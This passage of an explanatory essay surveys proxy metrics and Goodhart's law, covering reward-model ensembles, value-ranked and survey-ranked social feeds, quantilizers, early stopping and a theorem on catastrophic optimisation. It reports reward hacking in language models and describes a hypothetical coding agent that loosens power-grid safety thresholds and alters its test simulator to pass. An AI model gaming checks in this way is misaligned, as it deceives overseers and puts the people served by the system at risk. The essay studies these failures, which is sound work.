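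Floors also have weaknesses. Once the feed in the example has three informative posts, the system has no reason to add a fourth. It may also be impossible to meet several floors at once, which is probably why Amazon's research agent never satisfied its three criteria for grouping books. Neither a floor nor a sum protects a quality that no metric measures. If neither count measures accuracy, the feed can fill with false posts under any of the three rules.

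Large platforms already combine many metrics. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven platforms. Platforms order a feed by a weighted sum of predicted user actions, and often add hundreds of further terms or adjustments. They find it hard to choose the weights that retain users longest, because experiments can test only a few combinations and it is difficult to separate the effects of posts from differences between users in ordinary usage data.

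A feed has to put posts in some order, so it needs a rule for combining its measures. The advice to keep several measures separate suits launch decisions better. Before releasing a new version, people can compare the changes in clicks, quality and survey answers, and ask why one has fallen.

### Proxies that make the same mistake

Combining proxies helps most when their errors are unrelated. Researchers have studied this with ensembles, which are groups of reward models whose scores are combined, usually by averaging. Suppose the goal and each model's error are normally distributed with equal variance, as in the earlier example where choosing by one proxy achieved 71% of the attainable gain. The table shows the results of choosing the answer with the highest average score.

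| Reward models in the average | Gain if their errors are unrelated | Gain if they share half of the error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 4 | 89% | 78% |
| 16 | 97% | 81% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 82% |

Averaging reward models cancels the errors particular to each one, but not the errors they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that with n unbiased reward models, the shortfall from the best attainable result shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. If the models share a bias, training converges on the optimum for their biased average.

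Checking whether the models disagree does not solve this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between models. If four models all overrate long answers, they will agree on too high a score for a long, poor one.

Experiments show the same limit. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that using an ensemble of reward models reduced reward hacking, in which a language model exploits errors in its reward model, but did not eliminate it, because the reward models all made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a model on the combined judgments of several evaluators. Its accuracy on maths problems improved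 at first, but with further training it fell while the evaluators' score kept rising.

Clicks, likes and watch time all record what people do in the moment, so a video that people regret watching can score well on all three. A platform that already has nine such signals would probably learn more from a measure with different flaws, such as a survey, than from a tenth signal of the same kind.

### Feeds ranked by chosen values

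Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people say what they wanted more or less of, using 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. These values include caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure.

1. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it supports each value.
2. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1 with a slider.
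3. The software multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total.

If someone gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for achievement gets a total of 3. On 4,562 posts that people had also rated, the model's scores were slightly closer to the human consensus than a typical individual rater's were.

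Researchers tested whether American users of X could tell a value-ranked version of their own feed from X's version. In an experiment with 141 people, the software ranked each feed by one value that the person held strongly. Participants picked the right feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% from guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people set sliders themselves. They were right 72.6% of the time if they had changed one slider and 61.5% if they had changed more.

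So people could often see the sliders' effect, though less clearly when they expressed a fuller set of wishes. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the order of posts in the two feeds for the 47 people who could change all 19 sliders. The average correlation was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. They conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. That conclusion goes too far, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero.

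Users could recognise a feed without being better off with it, and each experiment lasted a single session. The method is also another weighted sum. It raised posts full of values of every kind, because a post that expresses none, such as a picture of a sleeping cat, would score zero however much the user enjoyed it.

### Interviewing people about what they want

People may not know what to ask for until someone asks them questions. Popowski and colleagues asked 400 Americans to describe a feed they would like, then randomly assigned them to two groups to improve their descriptions. One group answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The other group got written instructions to consider similar points. Software built a feed from each description, using up to 20,000 Bluesky posts, and participants rated the top 20 posts in their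 old and new feeds.

| | Feed from the first description | Feed after the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Posts people liked | 50% | 56% |
| Posts people disliked | 28% | 22% |
| People who preferred this feed | 29% | 48% |

The remaining 23% had no preference. An improvement of 6 percentage points means about one more liked post in every 20. The written instructions produced no significant improvement, which suggests that the questioning mattered and not just the extra attempt.

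The interviews show that people's own descriptions can add information nobody had thought to measure. One person had asked for news about "my community", which the interviewer learned meant north-east Ohio. A sports fan named three American leagues and a martial arts competition missing from the first description. When the two feeds were shown side by side, the one built from the first description was mostly about soccer.

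The study compared interviews with the user's own first description, so it does not show that interviews beat a commercial feed. The interview also seems to have made people more demanding, since they rated even their first feed lower than the other group did. They had just spelled out their tastes, so they may have favoured posts that matched the new description.

### Survey answers as a ranking signal

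A platform cannot ask every user about every post, so the usual method is to ask a random sample of users about a post they have just seen, train a model to predict the answers, and add the prediction to the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the company's surveys asking people how well a video matches their interests. Users agreed with 48.3% of the matches identified by the company's earlier rules, and a new model raised this to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

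Ranking by predicted survey answers should raise survey ratings, so higher ratings are weak evidence that people were better off. The engagement figure is more informative about the commercial cost, and there was none in this test. Facebook had earlier begun ranking political content partly by whether it predicted people would call a post "worth your time". According to Cunningham and colleagues, this cut views of misinformation by 12% in a 15-day test in 2020.

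Surveys can also lead a company back to its old goal. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested three survey questions at Meta to see which best predicted whether someone would use the platform the next day. Asking how likely people were to return for similar posts raised prediction accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking whether a video was worth their time, or matched their interests, did not significantly improve it.

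The team then promoted videos with a high predicted chance of a positive answer, demoted those with a low one and left the rest alone. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, while reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. A question about time well spent may be a better guide to users' interests when the answers do not predict whether they return, since people also return to things they regret. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish longer-term value to users.

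Other companies ask users about something closer to the goal. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the dating app Hinge asks users how their dates went, and a good date is closer to what they came for than a long session on the app. At Pinterest, Kapil, Giemza and colleagues had at least ten users rate the visual appeal of each of 5,000 images, then trained a model on the average ratings. Using the model's scores reduced the number of sessions in which people met low-quality content and increased the number in which they found what they were looking for. Averaging works for visual appeal because tastes overlap, but it would be of little use for predicting whether a particular person wants a bread recipe.

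### Sparse answers and narrow feeds

Surveys collect few answers, and the predictions built on them can be poor. One platform told a workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. People also answer differently depending on whether they are asked if a post makes them angry or if it would make other people angry.

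The people who answer a survey may also differ from users as a whole. Companies correct for this by giving more weight to groups that answer less. If light users are half of all users but only a fifth of respondents, each of their answers counts 2.5 times and each heavy user's answer counts 0.625 times. This corrects for differences that the company records, such as age and activity, but it does not help if the most dissatisfied people in every group close the survey without answering.

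These are good reasons to distrust a single predicted answer, but not to prefer engagement data. Engagement data also have a sampling problem, because a small share of users produces most of the clicks. A random survey gives light users a chance to respond, and it is harder to manipulate than a button anyone can press. Cunningham and colleagues report that some people use reporting and blocking tools strategically to push down other users' posts.

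The worry about narrow feeds has some support. Several of Popowski's participants preferred their first feed because the later one was repetitive, and Milli's participants mostly removed posts by their political opponents when they could choose. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can reduce the presence of any value. They also suggest "bridging", which promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Bridging has some support from an internal Facebook study from 2020, in which comments that drew responses from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Neither suggestion has been tested in the value-ranking experiments, so their effect on those feeds is unknown.

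### Who decides when people disagree?

Someone other than the users has to set any minimum standard that overrides their choices, and involving more people does not determine who. Personal settings avoid some disagreements, because two users can have different feeds. But the platform still chooses the default, and most people keep it. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to switch the setting on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

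Averaging people's wishes may satisfy nobody. If half of users give tradition a weight of 1 and half give it −1, the average is 0, and the default feed ignores a value that everyone feels strongly about. Voting can also fail. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three possible defaults as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Calm | Varied | Lively |
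| B | Varied | Lively | Calm |
| C | Lively | Calm | Varied |

Two groups prefer calm to varied, two prefer varied to lively, and two prefer lively to calm. Whichever default the platform adopts, a majority would prefer one of the other two, so the result of a series of votes depends on who sets their order.

Thomas and Uminsky offer questions for designers to ask, but no rule for settling such conflicts. They cite Tom Slee's suggestion that journalists without Facebook's financial incentives would be better placed than the company to deal with the ethical problems of its news feed. Giving journalists this role would remove one conflict of interest, but they also have a stake in which news a feed promotes.

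The problem is harder when a system distributes something scarce. A hospital cannot set a separate entry rule for each patient when a care programme has limited places. Choosing by chronic conditions would favour different patients than choosing by likely emergency visits. Patients could have told the designers of the cost-based software that some sick people get little care. That might have prevented the software's worst error, but the hospital would still have had to decide which patients to turn away.

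## Limiting how hard a metric is optimised

Even a good set of measures leaves something out, so designers may prefer to keep an imperfect metric and optimise it less hard. Maier and colleagues recommend this for general-purpose AI, although they doubt that anyone can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to make outcomes worse. Other researchers have proposed rules for setting the limit, all of which require designers to know something about the goal, though some require much more than others.

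### Choosing at random from the top 1%

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer, a system that picks one of the better actions at random instead of the one with the highest score.

1. Start with a trusted distribution, γ (the Greek letter gamma), which gives each action a probability. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, this could be how likely a person would be to take the action.
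2. Rank the actions by their expected score on the metric.
3. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of γ's probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

The remaining actions had a total probability of q, which must now become 1, so each becomes 1/q times as likely as before. All other actions become impossible. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as under γ. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, then

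expected harm = sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of γ(a) × c(a)

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If people acting normally cause a disaster once in a million actions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. A system that always picks the top score would cause a disaster every time if a disastrous action happened to score highest.

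This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected score. To keep the guarantee for every possible pattern of harm, a strategy can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely, so the best it can do is raise the top-scoring actions to that limit. Best-of-100 selection has the same limit, because an action can win only if it is among the 100 draws. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-100 averages about 2.51 and the quantilizer about 2.67.

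The best of a million actions would score 4.86 on average. If those high scores are genuine, the quantilizer loses almost half the benefit. It also cannot find a solution outside the trusted distribution.

The trusted distribution must also be safe. If ordinary behaviour caused a disaster once in 100 actions, a bound of 100 times that rate would allow a disaster on every action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that low average harm is not enough if large benefits offset large harms. Suppose the metric ignores an effect worth +10 for half of people's usual actions and −10 for the other half. The average is zero, so the usual behaviour looks safe. But if the harmful half scores slightly higher on the metric, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only harmful actions. Carey proves that the guarantee requires a limit on how far an action's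 true value can exceed its score. If the true value can be above or below the score by any amount, only imitating the trusted behaviour has a guarantee.

Repeated decisions weaken the bound too. With q = 0.01, a system that makes three separate choices can make a particular combination of actions a million times (100 × 100 × 100) as likely as usual. If the harms of separate choices simply add up, the total stays within 100 times the usual level. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions under a similar assumption, that harms are independent. A series of small trades that together crash a market would break that assumption.

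Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading metrics. A car was supposed to reach a finish line but earned points for being far to the right. A hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned points for leaning forward. A pinball player earned the usual game score but was not supposed to trap the ball between two bumpers. When trained to maximise these metrics, the car parked on the right-hand hill, the robot fell over and the pinball player trapped the ball.

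The quantilizers, which optimise less hard than the maximisers, avoided the worst behaviour and did better on all three tasks. But they beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations only with the hopping robot, where the best version learned from the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee.

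### When to stop training

Another rule stops training before performance on the intended goal can start to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives such a rule from the geometry of the problem.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each of these frequencies by the matching reward and adding the results gives the policy's expected reward. Plotted by their frequencies, all the possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

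The proxy and the goal point in different directions. If the angle between them is less than 90°, moving towards the proxy also raises the goal at first. Eventually the agent reaches a face of the shape. It then moves along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, which may lead away from the goal.

Suppose the designers believe the angle between the goal and the proxy is at most θ. If the agent moves at an angle φ to the proxy, its direction could be as much as φ + θ from the goal, and once that sum exceeds 90°, the goal may be falling. The proxy's gain per unit of movement, as a fraction of its maximum, is cos φ, which drops below sin θ exactly when φ + θ passes 90°. The designers can therefore tell when to stop by watching only the proxy.

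The table shows the rates of gain for θ = 30°, where the rule is to stop when the proxy's gain drops below 0.5.

| Angle between movement and proxy | Proxy's gain | Goal's gain, worst case | Goal's gain, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 50° | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

The rule stops the agent before the last row. This avoids a possible loss of 0.17 per unit of movement, but may give up a gain of 0.77.

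Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the proxy's rate of gain only falls during training, the rule picks the point along the route with the best worst-case result. They tested it in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, using proxies they made by mixing the true reward with a random one. Without the rule, the true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. With it, the true reward never fell, but the agents missed out on between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world.

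In the other 80.7% of cases, optimising the proxy fully did no harm, so stopping early could only reduce the reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. The 19.3% figure reflects how they generated their proxies, and is not an estimate of how often optimising the metrics companies use does harm.

The guarantee also depends on θ. If the real angle is larger than the designers assumed, performance on the goal can fall as far as it would have without the rule. Designers could estimate the angle by asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour, but this requires measuring the goal at least occasionally.

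### Changing the metric as the situation changes

If a metric works well only near the current situation, designers could use it for a while and then replace it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that omitted features end at their minimum, also analyse this remedy. They define a feature's sensitivity as how much true utility rises for each unit of the budget spent on it. In one version of their scheme, designers repeatedly pick the most and least sensitive features and have the system optimise only those two while the others stay fixed. With diminishing returns, this eventually reaches the best possible state.

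In a recommender example, true utility is the sum of four features whose squares can total at most 100. The feature with the lowest value is then always the most sensitive. Suppose the feed starts with high advertising revenue and low community well-being.

| Step | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Optimise revenue and well-being | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
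| Optimise revenue and engagement quality | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.83 |
| Optimise diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Changing the metric three times is enough to reach the best total of 20. Optimising a fixed metric of revenue and engagement quality would have given a total of about 14.1.

If the system can't keep the other features fixed, people can instead put only the most sensitive features in the metric. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided the system reduces an omitted feature only when doing so raises an included one. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to replace the metric in time. If it might destroy omitted features for almost no gain, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.

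Neth objects that the scheme requires knowledge that people lacked, which is why they used a proxy. In the table, the first step optimises well-being, which the company had left out because it was hard to measure. To calculate sensitivities, designers must also know how much each feature contributes to true utility, and they would struggle to keep a feature fixed if they couldn't observe it.

Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", is for designers to use the best proxy they have, stop when true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the process may never reach the best state, and utility could fall from the first step.

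Neth notes that even the direction of change can be hard to see, especially when effects are delayed. In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, designers who stopped optimising 0.2 units of happiness past the peak in true utility would already have lost more than half of the gain. Users noticed the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update within days, but the fall in activity after Facebook dropped some of its quality rules did not show up within a month.

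Designers also have to work out why outcomes are getting worse. A feed may deteriorate because of an election rather than the ranking, or the ranking may be improving the feed while something else harms it more. Keeping a random group of users on the old version would help separate the ranking's effects from other causes, at least for effects on individual users. Even after identifying the cause, an organisation may have legal or institutional reasons to keep optimising.

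### Why a very capable optimiser might need a limit

These rules matter most if strong optimisation of an imperfect metric tends to end very badly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that it does under certain conditions. They consider outcome-based objectives, which reward results regardless of how the agent achieves them. Such an objective can reward an agent for curing cancer even when nobody knows how to do it, but it also leaves the agent free to use methods nobody anticipated.

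One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. It is scored on how few outages occur and whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent reduces these shutdowns by loosening the thresholds, and passes the tests by altering the simulator. This makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. The designers could rule out either trick once they had thought of it, but there may be too many possible tricks to list in advance.

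In the model, the true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designers send the agent some information about this reward, and the agent uses it to build a proxy. Marklund and colleagues measure this information as the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is the minimum number of bits a fixed-length message would need to convey the information. The agent knows exactly how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

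They compare the result with two baselines.

- **Contemporary value, V₀:** the best average result from a policy chosen without any information about the world or people's preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for instance, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage.
- **Primordial value, V̄:** the best average result when an agent that knows the world perfectly maximises an objective chosen without any such information. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world into something nobody could live in.

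The main premise is that V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is much higher. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between the two. Their theorem states that avoiding catastrophe requires at least this many bits:

(1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ/2)

Here p is the highest chance of attaining any particular outcome, averaged over the ways the world might be. σ is the standard deviation of the results from the arbitrary objective. D(a, b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. If the designers provide less than this amount of information, the agent's average result is below the threshold. When the threshold is V₀, this means that a fully capable agent does worse on average than a policy chosen in complete ignorance.

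The factor 1/p appears because the designers have to specify the objective before the agent finds out which outcomes are possible. If each outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being possible, the agent will typically go about 1,000 places down its ranking before reaching a possible one, so roughly the first 1,000 places must contain mostly safe outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues consider a simple case in which outcomes are either safe or unsafe and the σ/2 term can be dropped. The table shows how much information an optimiser needs to do as well as a policy that is chosen in ignorance and is safe 90% of the time.

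| Chance that an arbitrary outcome is safe | Chance that an outcome is attainable | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,500 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 0.7 gigabytes |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 in a billion | 37 gigabytes |

Even the last figure would fit on an ordinary memory card. Marklund and colleagues suggest a much larger figure for the coding agent, millions or billions of terabytes. They assume that it takes terabytes to specify one outcome, which is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of their descriptions. If one record in a million is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 20 bits, however long the record is. The formula gives only a minimum, so the real requirement could be far higher, but nobody has measured the quantities that would show whether it is prohibitive.

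### Which assumptions matter most

Marklund and colleagues assume the gap between the two baselines rather than derive it. The assumption is plausible for an agent that can reshape the world in countless ways, but a system that only sorts a few hundred posts can't do anything so extreme. If it sorts them by an arbitrary objective, the feed will be about as good as a random one, so there is no gap and the theorem does not apply. Engagement metrics are also far from arbitrary, and the theorem accounts for whatever information they contain about people's preferences.

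The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that a blackout affecting 1,000 homes is bad would tell you nothing about one affecting 1,001. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, where all outcomes in a group share one value that is independent of the other groups' values. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

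That argument is less secure than the theorem. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being possible. If either all or none of them are possible, the chance p that at least one is possible is also one in a million, so 1/p is a million. If their chances are independent, p is about 63% and 1/p is about 1.6. Real outcomes probably lie between these extremes, so the amount of information required could vary enormously.

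The objective in the theorem also stays fixed once the designers specify it. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent ask questions and keep learning what people want, so that designers would have to specify less in advance. They also note that models are usually deployed after training has stopped and are then not explicitly maximising an outcome-based objective. It is an open question whether these models would still behave as if they were maximising one.

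### A little optimisation can help

Marklund and colleagues prove a companion result that they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from the policies that look best without any information, a penalty keeps it close to them, and a number λ (lambda) sets the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designers can send, some proxy and some positive λ give a better average result than V₀, provided that some of the starting policies may actually be better than others.

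When λ is very small, the agent chooses policies with higher proxy rewards slightly more often. The change in true reward then depends on the covariance between proxy and true reward across the starting policies. If policies with high proxy reward also tend to have high true reward, a small λ increases the true reward. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but the one a company already uses may not be suitable. It also doesn't specify how large the improvement is or what value of λ is too large.

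Together, the two theorems support limiting optimisation for agents that can affect the world in many ways and have fixed objectives that contain too little information. They do not justify the same limit for every system that optimises a metric.

### Would competing firms accept lower scores?

Limiting how hard a metric is optimised lowers the score that a company's customers and investors see, even when the limit improves the product. Suppose two companies sell AI assistants. A restrained version scores 6 on a public test and is worth 6 to its users, while a heavily optimised version scores 9 and is worth 4. If each company releases a different version, customers who choose by score buy the optimised one, and those who can judge what the assistants are worth buy the restrained one. The optimised version wins more customers unless at least half of them can judge this. The companies split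 the market the same way if both optimise heavily as they do if both show restraint, but users get an assistant worth 4 instead of 6.

Companies sometimes accept a lower score on a metric when they can see that pursuing a higher one would hurt them. Google reduced the adverts in its mobile search after finding that showing too many led people to ignore them. A company has less reason to hold back when the harm falls on people who are not its customers, or takes years to appear.

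Companies can also have good reasons to resist a limit. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining an AI system reduces the value it can produce. Raychev and colleagues got stories with higher ratings after loosening the penalty on their writing models. A limit that applied to every company would remove the competitive disadvantage. But a regulator would have to decide where to set it, and would need evidence about the goal as well as the metric.
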